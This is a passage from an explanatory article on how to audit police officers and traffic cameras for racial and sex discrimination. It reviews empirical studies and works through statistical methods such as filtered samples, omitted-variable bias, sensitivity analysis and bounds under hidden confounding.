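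This comes close to a direct effect of a neighbourhood's racial make-up on how heavily the police patrol it. It is not the effect of a driver's race, which the speed data didn't include. Cai and colleagues also didn't adjust for crashes or residents' complaints, which might explain the patrols. They caution that the pattern doesn't prove discriminatory intent. The timing is another weakness, because they measured speeds in 2019 and early 2020, but Mesa's stops were from 2014 to 2016.

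### Comparing tickets with the drivers on the road

The people who use each road are a better denominator than households. In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) estimated the racial mix of road users in Chicago from about 46 million trips recorded by mobile phones. They inferred travellers' race from the Census block group, a small neighbourhood, that each phone came from. They compared the racial mix of drivers on a road with that of the people who got camera tickets there and that of the people whom police stopped.

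Camera tickets matched the drivers on the road more closely than police stops did. Levinson (2024), in *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*, an article by one of the researchers, gives figures for roads where half the drivers are Black:

| | Black share | Implied rate for Black drivers relative to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers on the road | 50% | – |
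| Speed-camera tickets | about 54% | 1.2 times |
| Police stops | about 70% | 2.3 times |

Black drivers therefore still got somewhat more camera tickets than their share of the traffic would predict. Nebiyou Tilahun, who also worked on the study, told UIC Today that the reason was unclear and might be a confounder the researchers hadn't examined, such as the driver's age. If Black drivers on these roads were younger on average, and younger drivers speed more, the difference could arise without any effect of race.

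Xu and colleagues had a reasonable estimate of who drove past, but not of how fast each group drove. The 1.2 therefore measures a disparity among drivers on the same road, and may still include direct, indirect and confounded effects. Levinson goes further, writing that cameras "don't have racial bias". This is plausible for a camera that only compares a speed with a threshold, but the data can't establish it. If Black drivers drove more slowly than others and a biased camera ticketed them at lower speeds, the shares could be the same.

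The racial disparity in camera tickets may also have been larger than it looked. Police reports give each driver's race, but for camera tickets the researchers inferred it from the Census tract to which the city mailed the ticket. If every driver lived in a tract that was half Black, and a camera ticketed Black drivers 2.3 times as often as others, Black drivers would get 70% of the tickets, but the researchers would estimate 50%. The estimate would be correct if everyone lived in a tract with only one race. Chicago is quite segregated, so the real error is probably much smaller than 20 percentage points, but it affects only the camera figures, not the police ones.

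The cameras ticketed speeding, while police stops for moving violations also cover other offences, such as ignoring a stop sign. In the data Cai and colleagues used, speeding accounted for only 3% of all traffic stops in Chicago. The mix of offences, rather than the officers, could therefore explain some of the difference between 54% and 70%.

The statistician Dean Knox has since used these estimates as an expert for drivers suing Chicago over police stops (Knox 2025, *Declaration of Dean Knox, Ph.D*). Black drivers accounted for an estimated 26.4% of the miles driven in the city but 58.5% of the stops for faulty equipment, such as a broken light. They were stopped for this 3.9 times as often per mile as everyone else, which Knox expresses as "2.9 times more". Knox accepts that this doesn't definitively prove bias, because nobody has good data on whose cars have faulty equipment. The police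 could have been neutral if Black drivers had faulty equipment 3.9 times as often per mile, which Knox points out would be a very large difference.

For moving violations, Knox compared the drivers police stopped with the drivers at fault in crashes, a group that reflects dangerous driving. Black and Latino drivers made up an estimated 66.2% of at-fault drivers and 79.4% of stopped drivers, so the police stopped them about twice as often, relative to crashes, as other drivers. This comparison is closer to a direct effect because it partly accounts for how people drive. But police often stop drivers for offences that rarely cause crashes, and Knox had to guess the race of the at-fault drivers from their surnames.

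The numerator was also incomplete, because the police reported only 293,000 traffic stops to the state in 2024, while dispatchers logged about 506,000. The dispatch records don't give the driver's race, so nobody can tell whether including the missing stops would widen or narrow the disparity.

### Cameras as a yardstick for police tickets

To test the police, Quintanar used cameras to measure who was speeding. In late 2007, Lafayette, Louisiana, began using two vans that photographed every speeding driver they detected. The city moved the vans at random among approved locations without announcing where they would be. Quintanar compared a sample of the vans' daytime tickets with those that police officers wrote over the same five months.

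An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose Black drivers get 20 of every 100 tickets from the vans and 28 of every 100 from the police. The vans then ticket 20/80 = 0.25 Black drivers for each non-Black driver, and the police ticket 28/72 = 0.39. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 1.56, so the police were 1.56 times as likely to ticket a Black speeder as any other speeder. The calculation doesn't require the number of speeders of each race, because that number cancels out.

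It cancels only if the vans and the police observed the same speeders. Quintanar shows that they usually worked within a block or two of each other, and argues that people who drive through a neighbourhood must also use the busier roads nearby. But the busier roads also carry many people from elsewhere. In the poorest of the ZIP codes, the average speed limit was 28 mph where officers wrote tickets and 49 mph where the vans did. Quintanar adjusted for the speed limit and for how far over it each driver was going, which helps but doesn't ensure that the vans and the police observed the same drivers.

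Overall, a police ticket was 7.7 percentage points more likely than a van ticket to go to a Black driver. The difference was −1.4 points on main streets and +4.0 on neighbourhood streets, and neither was statistically significant. The overall difference was also not significant without adjustment for ZIP code. Quintanar's uncertainty calculation further weakens the overall result because it treated each ZIP code as a cluster, and such calculations often understate uncertainty when there are as few as four clusters.

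The results for sex were stronger. A police ticket was 13.5 percentage points more likely than a van ticket to go to a woman, and the difference was significant on both kinds of street. Quintanar also compared police tickets written in daylight with those written in darkness, when officers can't easily see the driver. This comparison doesn't depend on where the vans were, and Quintanar reports that its results were consistent with the main ones.

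If the assumptions hold, the method estimates the direct effect of race or sex on whether police ticket a speeding driver. The method is circular when used to audit cameras, because it assumes that the camera vans ticketed speeders of every race equally. An auditor who suspects that a camera misses some drivers needs another way to measure who was speeding.

In an investigation of the Phoenix police, the US Justice Department found that officers cited or arrested Hispanic drivers for speeding near school-zone cameras at more than one and a half times the rate for white drivers (Michigan Public, 2024). The department closed the investigation and retracted its findings of constitutional violations in May 2025, under the Trump administration, according to *DOJ Investigation of Phoenix Police Department*, a case summary by Hudson-Erdman and Cantoral (2021) that has since been updated.

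### Measuring the speed of drivers who got no ticket

The most direct solution is to measure everyone's speed. Researchers did this on the New Jersey Turnpike in 2001, after complaints that state troopers stopped too many Black drivers. According to CBS News, radar cameras photographed tens of thousands of drivers, and teams of three judged each driver's race without knowing the speed. Black drivers went at least 15 mph over the limit much more often than other drivers, although there was little difference in 55 mph zones.

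Lange (2005) reports that the Black share of speeders closely matched the Black share of the drivers whom troopers stopped. The difference in speeding rates could therefore account for the disparity in stops, with little of it caused by the troopers. But the troopers' records didn't give the exact location of each stop, so the totals could have matched even if troopers stopped too many Black drivers in the 55 mph zones and too few elsewhere.

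Researchers have to measure speed independently because the speed on a police ticket can reflect discrimination. Florida drivers pay about $75 more if the ticket puts them 10 mph over the limit instead of 9, and officers often write down 9 as a favour. EconoFact's *Is there evidence of racial disparities in traffic stops in Florida?* (2021) reports that 34% of white drivers' tickets were for exactly 9 mph over, compared with 25% of minority drivers' tickets, and that fewer than 1% of all tickets were for 8 or 10 mph over.

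Suppose two drivers are each going 15 mph over the limit, and an officer records 9 mph over for the white driver and 15 for the Black driver. An auditor who compares fines at the same recorded speed would find nothing wrong, because the recorded speed already reflects the officer's leniency toward the white driver. The same problem would arise with a camera that detects phone use if an auditor used the software's own classification as the record of who was holding a phone.

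### Lyft drivers in Florida

Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, came closest to the full record. They used data on 222,838 people who drove in Florida for the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose app logs each driver's position every few seconds, whether or not police are nearby. They analysed a sample of 19,356,683 records from the more than 40 billion logged from 2017 to 2020.

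They built the record in several steps:

1. They calculated speed from the distance between two positions ten seconds apart, and matched each position to a road and its speed limit.
2. They matched state records of speeding tickets to Lyft trips, using the driver's licence number and the time of the stop.
3. They corrected the time on the police record by looking for the moment when the car began to slow down.
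4. They chose one position before each stop as the likely moment of the offence. They preferred positions where the speed limit matched the one on the ticket, then the highest speed, then the position closest in time to the stop.
5. They matched drivers to Florida's voter rolls, which include self-reported race. This worked for 45.7% of them, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). From these drivers, the researchers trained a model to predict everyone's race from information such as names and profile photographs.

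Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a ticket at the same speed, and paid 23% to 34% more in fines. The researchers also compared drivers at similar places and times and in similar vehicles. More time on the road can't explain the difference, because the researchers compared individual moments of driving. Higher speeds can't explain it either, because they measured the speed of all drivers, including those who got no ticket.

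This is close to a direct effect. In terms of the camera diagram, the researchers fixed the main mediator, speed, and several of the factors in Z, then compared the chance of a ticket for drivers of different races. They didn't have to start with the drivers whom officers had chosen to stop. Starting there can badly distort the comparison because, as the researchers explain in a summary for the Cato Institute, officers might stop minority drivers at any speed but only the fastest white drivers, which would make the two groups of stopped drivers very different.

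The result therefore combines the decision to stop a driver with the decision to write a ticket. Beckwith, in *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*, incorrectly describes minority drivers as 24% to 33% more likely to be "cited during a traffic stop". That would be a ticket rate among stopped drivers, but the figures from Aggarwal and colleagues are for drivers on the road, most of whom were not stopped.

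The effect is large in relative terms but small per hour of driving. At the upper end, it amounts to roughly one extra ticket in 28 years of full-time driving. The hourly effect is small partly because it is averaged over all driving, including times when no officer could have written a speeding ticket. Lyft drivers were not speeding at all in 85% of the records, and were speeding by a notable amount in only 3.4%. The difference is much larger when a driver is already well over the limit.

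An officer can see tailgating, a broken light or a lane change without a signal, but a phone's location data doesn't show these. If they differed by race among drivers at the same speed, part of the 24% to 33% would be confounded. A speed averaged over ten seconds can also miss a short burst, since a car doing 70 mph covers more than 300 metres in that time. The model also sometimes gets a driver's race wrong. Random errors usually make a difference look smaller, but errors related to where people drive could make it look smaller or larger.

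The Ford School of Public Policy notes that the analysis uses only about 1,400 tickets, since Lyft drivers have good reasons to avoid them. That leaves little data for separate estimates by road or speed. The Becker Friedman Institute says the findings might not hold for other drivers or outside Florida.

The researchers attribute the difference to prejudice because they found no significant racial differences in accidents or repeat offences that might have given officers a practical reason to treat the groups differently. This makes a practical reason less likely, but a mistaken belief that minority drivers were more dangerous could also explain the tickets. The estimate of a direct effect doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

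All of this evidence concerns police officers. The researchers suggest that speed cameras could reduce selective enforcement, and a fixed threshold would remove an officer's choice of whom to stop. But they didn't study cameras, so their results can't show that cameras treat drivers equally. The results apply even less to phone-detection cameras, because their software has to interpret a picture of the driver.

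A speed-camera agency could run a similar study with much less work, because its equipment already measures speeds at a known place and time. It would need to keep the readings for drivers who got no ticket and find out the drivers' race. Matching number plates to voter rolls would create a sensitive file on the movements of innocent people, and would sometimes identify the wrong person. Officials in Lafayette estimated that someone other than the registered owner was driving 5% to 10% of the time. The New Jersey method avoids both problems because reviewers judge race from a photograph, without knowing the driver's speed, and the auditor never needs a name.

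## Auditing only the cases that passed an earlier filter

If an agency deletes the photographs that its software doesn't flag, an auditor can study only the flagged ones. Comparing how often reviewers confirm flagged photographs from each group can make fair reviewers look biased, because the software may send them stronger evidence against one group than against the other.

Suppose 10,000 drivers from each of two groups pass a camera that detects phone use. In each group, 80 drivers are clearly holding a phone and 200 are holding something that might be one. The software flags all the clear phones, but it flags unclear objects on weaker evidence in group 1, so it flags 120 of the 200 in that group and only 20 of the 200 in group 0. A reviewer who ignores the group then confirms 90% of the clear phones and 10% of the unclear objects.

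| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear phones flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Unclear objects flagged | 20 | 120 |
| Fines for clear phones | 72 | 72 |
| Fines for unclear objects | 2 | 12 |
| Share of flagged photographs confirmed | 74% | 42% |

The reviewer treats the groups alike, and group 1 gets ten more fines because of the software. But an auditor who sees only the bottom row would conclude that the reviewer favours group 1. The auditor would reach the same conclusion even if the reviewer were twice as likely to confirm an unclear object from group 1 as from group 0, because the confirmation rate for group 1 would be only 48%.

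A different software fault could make the same fair reviewer look harsh. If dark sleeves hid all the unclear objects in group 1, the reviewer would see only clear phones from that group and confirm 90% of them.

### Stops that would not have happened

Police records have a similar gap, because they list the people officers stopped but not the people officers saw and let pass. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020) that these records hide discrimination if race affects whom officers stop.

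Officers who see an assault will probably stop the attacker whatever their race, but they might stop a minority pedestrian for jaywalking and ignore a white one. Knox and colleagues call this a racial stop. The recorded stops of white people are then all for offenses like assault, while those of minority people include jaywalking too. Since officers use force more often in assaults, the records could show more force per stop against white people even if officers treat minority people worse in both situations.

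Knox and colleagues reanalysed about 5 million stops of pedestrians in New York between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had used to study police force. Fryer's approach compares people whom officers stopped. It implies that 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic people would not have happened if those people had been white. Knox and colleagues' correction is:

Effect among stopped minority people = observed gap in force rates + ρ × force rate among stopped white people

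Here ρ is the share of minority stops that were racial stops, meaning that officers would have let a white person pass. Out of every 100 uses of force against Black and Hispanic people, Fryer's approach treats 90 as force that white people would also have faced and the other 10 as discriminatory. But if about 32% of the stops were racial stops, white people would not have faced about 29 of those 90 uses of force, so the discriminatory share is about 10 + 29 = 39%.

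The extra 29 points therefore come from counting force in stops that would not have taken place. We can't tell from the stop records how many such stops there were, since the records are consistent with almost any value of ρ. Knox and colleagues took the 32% for Black people from a study that compared stops with earlier arrests. Another study, based on how often stops produced evidence of a crime, implied at least 34%. The agreement is encouraging, although both studies relied on the New York police's own records.

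Knox and colleagues also assume that racial stops are no more likely to lead to force than other stops. In *bias both ways*, the political scientist Macartan Humphreys shows that without this assumption, the records can exaggerate discrimination. In one example, half the officers are diligent and rarely violent, and the other half make few stops but often use force against minority people. Being from a minority raises the chance of a stop from 50% to 60% with a diligent officer, and from 10% to 20% with a violent one. Violent officers therefore make 25% of the minority stops but only 17% of the white ones. The records show a gap in force of 27.5 percentage points, but the direct effect of race among the people stopped is only 25 points.

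### Measuring discrimination at the second decision

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that a researcher can measure discrimination in a later decision even if an earlier one was discriminatory. Their example is a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge someone. The arrest comes after the officer perceives the person's race but before the prosecutor does. If the researcher asks only what the prosecutor would have done if they had perceived a different race, the arrest has already happened and stays the same in the comparison.

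Let M = 1 mean that the case passed the filter, which here is the arrest. Let A be the group to which the second decider thinks the person belongs, and Y(1) and Y(0) be the decisions that person would get if the decider perceived them as belonging to group 1 or group 0. The effect is:

Second-decision effect = P[Y(1) | M = 1] − P[Y(0) | M = 1]

To estimate it from records, Gaebler and colleagues use a condition called subset ignorability:

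Y(a) ⫫ A | X, M = 1, for a = 0 and a = 1

The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", and X is everything recorded about the case. Among cases that passed the filter and look the same on record, the perceived group must be unrelated to what the decider would do under either perception. Every combination of recorded features must also include cases from both groups. The researcher can then compare the groups within each combination and average the differences, weighting each combination by its share of the cases that passed the filter.

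In the camera example, the auditor needs to record whether each object was clear. The reviewer confirms 90% of clear phones and 10% of unclear objects in both groups, so the differences between the groups are zero and the estimated effect is correctly zero, even though the software was biased.

The condition fails if the decider used information that the researcher doesn't have and that differs between the groups. For example, prosecutors might read witness statements that are missing from the researcher's files and are more common in white people's cases. The comparison is also impossible if police arrested only Black people for an offence.

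Gaebler and colleagues simulated arrests and charges with different amounts of discrimination at each step. When the researcher had the criminal history, the perceived race and the officer's report, the estimates of discrimination in charging were accurate no matter how biased the arrests were. Without the officer's report, the estimates were too low, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 1% to 30% of the time.

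### Charging decisions after felony arrests

Gaebler and colleagues then studied felony arrests from 2013 to 2019 in a large American county. In their introduction, they describe the data as approximately 20,000 arrests, but they analysed 25,918 for race and 34,871 for gender. They adjusted for criminal history, the alleged offence, the place and time, and details such as whether a weapon was involved.

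| Comparison | Charging rates before adjustment | Estimated effect on charging (95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black and white people | 51% and 50% | −0.8 points (−1.8 to 0.2) |
| Men and women | 51% and 45% | +2.5 points (1.4 to 3.7) |

Prosecutors therefore charged Black and white people at about the same rate in similar cases, and charged men slightly more often than women. The data lacked some evidence that prosecutors used, such as forensic results. A missing factor as influential as criminal history could not have reversed either result, but one as influential as the alleged offence could have changed the conclusion about race. In the most extreme case considered, the effect of race could have been more than 13 points. The small estimate for race is good evidence only if the data left out nothing as influential as the alleged offence.

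Even fair charging decisions can reproduce a disparity created by the police. Among 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession, prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly identical rates. But 62% of the people charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents, because prosecutors could choose only among people the police had arrested.

### When one officer makes both decisions

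Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, object that subset ignorability is very unlikely to hold when the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force. An officer's suspicion can affect both decisions and usually goes unrecorded. If officers stop white people only for assault but stop minority people for jaywalking too, subset ignorability requires officers to be equally ready to use force in assault and jaywalking stops. If the groups also differed before the stop in some unrecorded way, it would hold only if the error from that difference exactly cancelled the error from the filter.

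This objection is strong against studies of police use of force but weaker against the charging study. Knox and colleagues accept that the condition holds if no unrecorded factor influences both decisions, and Gaebler and colleagues accept that discrimination is hard to isolate when one person makes both. In practice, the objection's strength depends on whether the auditor has data on everything that influenced the second decision and could also have influenced the first.

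### What flagged photographs show about reviewers

A camera with human review is more like the prosecutor's office than the street, because the auditor can obtain the same cropped photograph that the reviewer saw. The quality of that photograph affects both the software and the reviewer. The file doesn't record the reviewer's mood, but mood would cause bias only if it also differed between the groups' photographs, for example because one reviewer worked nights and one group drove more at night. Recording the reviewer and the shift would deal with that.

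No two photographs are identical, so the auditor has to summarise them. The software's confidence score is a bad summary if the software is biased. Suppose it adds 0.2 to the score of every photograph from group 1. A photograph from group 1 that scores 0.7 then contains only as much evidence as one from group 0 that scores 0.5. If the auditor compares photographs with equal scores, a fair reviewer will again seem to favour group 1. The auditor would do better to have independent raters judge how clearly each photograph shows a phone, with skin and clothing masked where possible.

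The randomised test of reviewers described earlier does not need a summary, and it works even if the software is biased. Its result applies only to photographs the software flags, and changing the software could change the result by sending the reviewers different photographs.

### What they can't show about the software

The flagged photographs leave out any offences that the software missed, and they can't even show whether it flags one group on weaker evidence.

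In the example, the software flagged 10% of the unclear objects in group 0 and 60% of those in group 1. Suppose instead that it flagged 10% in both groups, and that 1,200 drivers in group 1, rather than 200, were holding unclear objects. It would still flag 20 unclear objects from group 0 and 120 from group 1. The reviewer would see the same photographs and issue the same fines, but the software would be treating both groups alike.

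An outcome test compares how often decisions about each group turn out to be right. Because group 1's confirmation rate is low, the test would indicate bias in the software in both versions of the example, and it would be wrong in the second. It also depends on the reviewers being right. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) presents a more cautious outcome test. In simulations, it was nearly always correct when it indicated discrimination, but it detected discrimination less often when the groups' underlying rates differed more.

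Keeping a random sample of unflagged photographs would let the auditor tell the two versions of the example apart. Among 1,000 unflagged photographs of drivers in group 1, about 8 would show an unclear object in the original version, compared with about 110 in the version where the software is fair. The sample would also help the auditor find clear phones that the software missed.

If the auditor knows only each group's share of the traffic, a formula from Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, gives the combined effect of the software and the reviewer:

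Risk ratio = ratio of confirmation rates × (odds that a flagged photograph is from group 1 ÷ odds that any photograph is from group 1)

In the example, this ratio is (42% ÷ 74%) × (2 ÷ 1) = 1.14, so drivers in group 1 are 1.14 times as likely to get a fine. The ratio measures an effect of group membership only if the two groups' photographs are otherwise comparable. It is 1.14 in both versions of the example, but in the second version the difference comes from what the drivers were holding.

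Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to New York's police stops and found that ignoring the filter could understate the effect of race on the risk of force by a factor of 10 or more. They had to use population surveys to estimate whom the police encountered, which brings back the denominator problem.

### Why random assignment at birth isn't enough

A filter can confound a comparison of men and women even though sex at birth is close to random. Suppose half of all male drivers and half of all female drivers are running late. Men speed whether or not they are late, but women speed only when they are late. Sex and lateness are unrelated among all drivers, but among speeding drivers, all of the women are late and only half of the men are. If lateness also makes people use their phones, a comparison of phone offences among speeding drivers will mix up the effects of sex and lateness.

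Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, examine what this means for counterfactual fairness, which asks what would have happened if a person's sex had been different from birth. Their example is a set of law school applicants. If the male applicants had been born female, some might never have gone to college or applied, so the women who did apply are not a reliable guide to what those men's grades would have been. The models that researchers usually fit to such data require what Fawkes and colleagues call ignorability under selection:

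X(a) ⫫ A | M = 1, for every value a

Here, A is sex at birth, X(a) is what a person's recorded features would have been if the person had been born with sex a, and M = 1 means the person is in the dataset. The condition holds if the data cover the whole population or a random sample of it. Otherwise, it generally holds only if the effects of the filter happen to cancel out.

Fawkes and colleagues prove that the condition fails for Adult, the set of US census records used in several of the audits described earlier. Women are only 0.475 times as likely as men to be in Adult, so if the condition held, no woman could have more than a 47.5% chance of being included, whatever her recorded features. But Adult includes everyone in the census data who met certain criteria, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100, so a woman who met them was certain to be included.

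A predictor built to be counterfactually fair with such a model is guaranteed only to give men and women in the dataset the same distribution of predictions. Fawkes and colleagues add that the usual formulas for separating direct from indirect effects may also fail on these records. They leave race out of the analysis because it is correlated with parents' education and neighbourhood even at birth, and so is not close to random.

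Barach's audit also used Adult, but it avoided this problem because it changed only the protected attributes in each record. As Fawkes and colleagues point out, changing only the attribute is correct if the question is what would have happened if an applicant's sex had been different at the moment of application. For a traffic camera, the corresponding moment is when it takes the photograph, so nothing the driver did before then has to change.

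## When road conditions and driver traits are not recorded

An auditor who reruns a photograph keeps the weather the same, but one who works from records compares different cars, which may have passed in different conditions. If nobody recorded those conditions, the auditor could find a direct effect that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

Suppose a speed camera ignores which group a driver belongs to. At some sites, low sun puts glare on the number plates, so the camera tickets 90% of speeding cars at clear sites and only 60% at sites with glare. Of group 1's speeding cars, 80% pass clear sites, compared with 40% of group 0's. The ticket rates among speeding cars are:

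- Group 1: 80% × 90% + 20% × 60% = 84%
- Group 0: 40% × 90% + 60% × 60% = 72%

An auditor whose records include each driver's speed and group but not the glare would report a direct effect of 12 percentage points. The true effect is zero, because the camera treats the groups alike at both kinds of site.

### How large the error is

The 12 points come from two other numbers. Every speeding car has at least a 60% chance of a ticket, and passing a clear site adds 30 points. Group 1 gets those 30 points for 80% of its cars and group 0 for 40%, so the rates differ by (80% − 40%) × 30 = 12 points. In general:

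Bias = imbalance between the groups × effect of the unrecorded factor on the ticket rate

Leaving out glare causes an error only if one group encounters it more often than the other and it affects whether the camera can read plates. If glare affects the two groups' tickets differently, the rule still gives the exact error in group 1's direct effect, as long as the auditor uses the effect of glare on group 0's cars.

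Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) derive the same product for regression models. Their example is a survey in Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages had more favourable attitudes to peace than their neighbours. A sceptic might suspect that people near the centre of a village were injured more often and had different attitudes to begin with. The size of the error would then depend on how much more often they were injured and how much their initial attitudes differed.

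*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) notes that researchers often use the rule informally to work out the direction of the error. Here, clear sites are more common in group 1 and raise the ticket rate, so leaving them out exaggerates group 1's disadvantage. If clear sites are more common in group 0 instead, leaving them out can hide a real disadvantage. Suppose the camera tickets group 1's speeding cars at 90% at clear sites and 60% at other sites, as before, but group 0's at only 78% and 48%. Suppose also that 40% of group 1's speeding cars pass clear sites, compared with 80% of group 0's.

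- Group 1: 40% × 90% + 60% × 60% = 72%
- Group 0: 80% × 78% + 20% × 48% = 72%

The camera is 12 points harsher on group 1 at every site, and the records show no difference at all.

### A sensitivity table

Without a record of the glare, the auditor can't calculate the bias, but can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate what it would be for any assumed strength of glare. The table shows how much of the 12-point gap would remain as a direct effect for each assumed strength.

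| Imbalance between the groups | Factor changes ticket rate by 10 points | By 20 points | By 30 points | By 40 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 20 points | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 40 points | 8 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 60 points | 6 | 0 | −6 | −12 |

People who disagree about the camera can now argue about which cell is realistic. The rule also excludes some explanations. Neither a factor's imbalance nor its effect can exceed 100 points, so each must be at least 12 points for the factor to explain the whole gap. If they are equal, each must be about 35 points.

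Cinelli and Hazlett condense this kind of table into one figure, the robustness value. They measure a confounder's strength by two shares, the share it explains of the variation in group membership and the share it explains of the variation in tickets that group membership leaves unexplained. If both shares are below the robustness value, the confounder can't account for the whole gap. With equal numbers of speeding cars in each group, the robustness value of the 12-point gap is about 14%. Glare explains about 17% of the variation in group membership and 11% of the remaining variation in tickets, which is just enough to account for the whole gap.

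Researchers can get the robustness value from ordinary regression output, but few report it or any similar measure. Cinelli and Hazlett counted 64 papers in three leading political science journals in 2017 that made causal claims without a randomised experiment, and found that only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

The same reasoning works for ratios. In the Florida study of Lyft drivers, minority drivers were at least 24% more likely than white drivers to get a ticket at the same speed. Suppose some unrecorded habit, such as tailgating, doubles the chance of a ticket, and white drivers do it 10% of the time. Minority drivers would have to do it about 36% of the time for that habit alone to explain the 24% difference. That gap seems large for people doing the same job at the same speed, though several habits together could explain the difference.

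The best remedy is to record the factor. A camera that logs the time, place and direction of travel already records most of what determines glare, because the auditor can calculate the sun's position from them. The auditor can then reweight group 0's cars so that clear sites count for 80% of them, which raises the group's rate to 84% and removes the false effect. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) suggests this kind of weighting for comparing a model's performance across groups. Even the most accurate possible model can do worse on a group whose cases are harder.

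### Which unrecorded factors matter

Glare links the attribute and the decision. A factor that links speed and the decision, such as rain in the earlier example, can also distort the direct effect.

Suppose it rains half the time for both groups. In dry weather, 20% of each group's cars speed. In the rain, 20% of group 1's cars speed, but only 5% of group 0's do. Half of group 1's speeding cars therefore pass in dry weather, compared with 80% of group 0's. If the camera tickets 90% of speeding cars in dry weather and 60% in the rain, it tickets 75% of group 1's speeding cars and 84% of group 0's. The auditor would report a direct effect of 9 points in group 1's favour, which is the −30-point imbalance in the share passing in dry weather times the rain's 30-point effect on ticketing.

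Therefore, only the imbalance among cars at the same speed matters. The error would disappear if rain reduced speeding by the same proportion in both groups.

An unrecorded taste for fast cars is less of a problem. It may link red paint and speed, but it doesn't change how a camera treats a car at a given speed, so a comparison of red and grey cars at the same speed is still correct. In explaining the rest of the gap, the auditor would attribute to the paint some speeding that came from the taste, and so would overestimate the indirect effect and underestimate the confounded effect.

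Most driver traits, such as running late, being young or enjoying risk, affect a speed camera's decision only by changing how fast someone drives, which the camera records. Only traits that change the outcome at the same speed, such as keeping a dirty number plate, can bias an estimate of the direct effect.

### When adjusting removes the effect

An auditor who adjusts for every variable in the file to deal with confounding can remove part of the effect they want to measure.

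In the earlier example of red and grey cars, the camera ticketed 90% of speeding red cars and 80% of speeding grey ones. Suppose the gap arises only because red cars photograph more clearly. The agency issues a ticket for 95% of clear photographs and 45% of blurred ones, and 90% of the red cars' photographs are clear, compared with 70% of the grey cars'. An auditor who compares only equally clear photographs would find no difference between red and grey cars. But red paint raises the chance of a ticket by 10 percentage points, and taking the photograph is part of what the camera does.

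Leaving clarity out isn't ideal either, because glare also affects it. The auditor should instead adjust for causes of blur that the paint can't influence, such as the sun's angle and the weather when the car arrived.

Gaebler and colleagues give a rule that covers such cases. They say an auditor should adjust only for factors settled before the decision-maker perceives the attribute. An audit of a prosecutor can therefore adjust for the police report, but an audit of the officer who wrote it can't, because the officer may have described the same behaviour differently for a suspect of another race.

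### Bounds without any limit on confounding

Auditors who do not want to guess how strong an unrecorded factor is can calculate bounds, which give the full range of effects consistent with the records.

With no assumptions, the range of possible direct effects is too wide to be useful. The records show that 84% of group 1's speeding cars got tickets, but not how many of the same cars would have got tickets if they had belonged to group 0, which could be anything from none to all. The direct effect on group 1 is therefore somewhere between −16 and +84 points. For both groups together, a formula in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) gives −44 to +56 points if the groups are equally large. For a yes-or-no decision, these ranges are always 100 points wide and always include zero, so more data of the same kind won't narrow them or rule out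 a zero effect.

The same work also lets an auditor limit the share of cases in which hidden confounding is possible. In the glare example, the range includes zero unless that share is below about 7%. Suppose 50 cars from each group were speeding, and 42 from group 1 and 36 from group 0 got tickets, a gap of 12 percentage points. Hidden confounding in 7 of the 100 cases could explain this gap. If 7 of group 0's cars had plates that no camera could read, whoever was driving, the other 43 would have a ticket rate of 36/43, or 84%, the same as group 1's.

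### Bounds with a limit

To get a narrower range, the auditor has to assume a limit on how strong the confounding can be. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) does this for the direct, indirect and confounded effects, using a number called Γ (gamma). Roughly, learning the unrecorded factor for a car could raise or lower the odds that the car belonged to group 1 by at most a factor of Γ. When Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding and the effect is a single number.

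In the glare example, 28% of group 0's speeding cars got no ticket. With Γ = 1.5, cars like these must make up at least 28% / 1.5 = 18.7% of group 1's speeding cars. So at most 81.3% of group 1's speeding cars would have got tickets as members of group 0. Since 84% of them actually got tickets, the direct effect is at least 84 − 81.3 = 2.7 percentage points. A similar calculation gives the upper bound.

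| Γ | Range of the direct effect on group 1's speeding cars |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 points |
| 1.2 | 7.3 to 17.6 points |
| 1.5 | 2.7 to 26 points |
| 1.75 | 0 to 33 points |
| 3 | −6.7 to 60 points |

An auditor who set Γ to 1.5 would conclude that there is discrimination, but the true effect in this example is zero. Γ needs to be 3 here because sites with glare have three speeding cars from group 0 for each one from group 1, even though the groups have equal numbers of speeding cars overall. With Γ at 3, the range of possible effects is too wide to tell whether there is discrimination. Schröder and colleagues state that their bounds are guaranteed to contain the true effect only if Γ is large enough, and an auditor can't tell from the records how large it must be.

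They tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true effects, and the bounds contained those effects once Γ was high enough. They also used the bounds to train fairer prediction models. A model trained to be fair on the assumption of no hidden confounding still had an average direct effect of 0.05 to 0.06, though this varied a lot between runs. A model trained to keep the worst case small had an average direct effect of 0.00 to 0.01.

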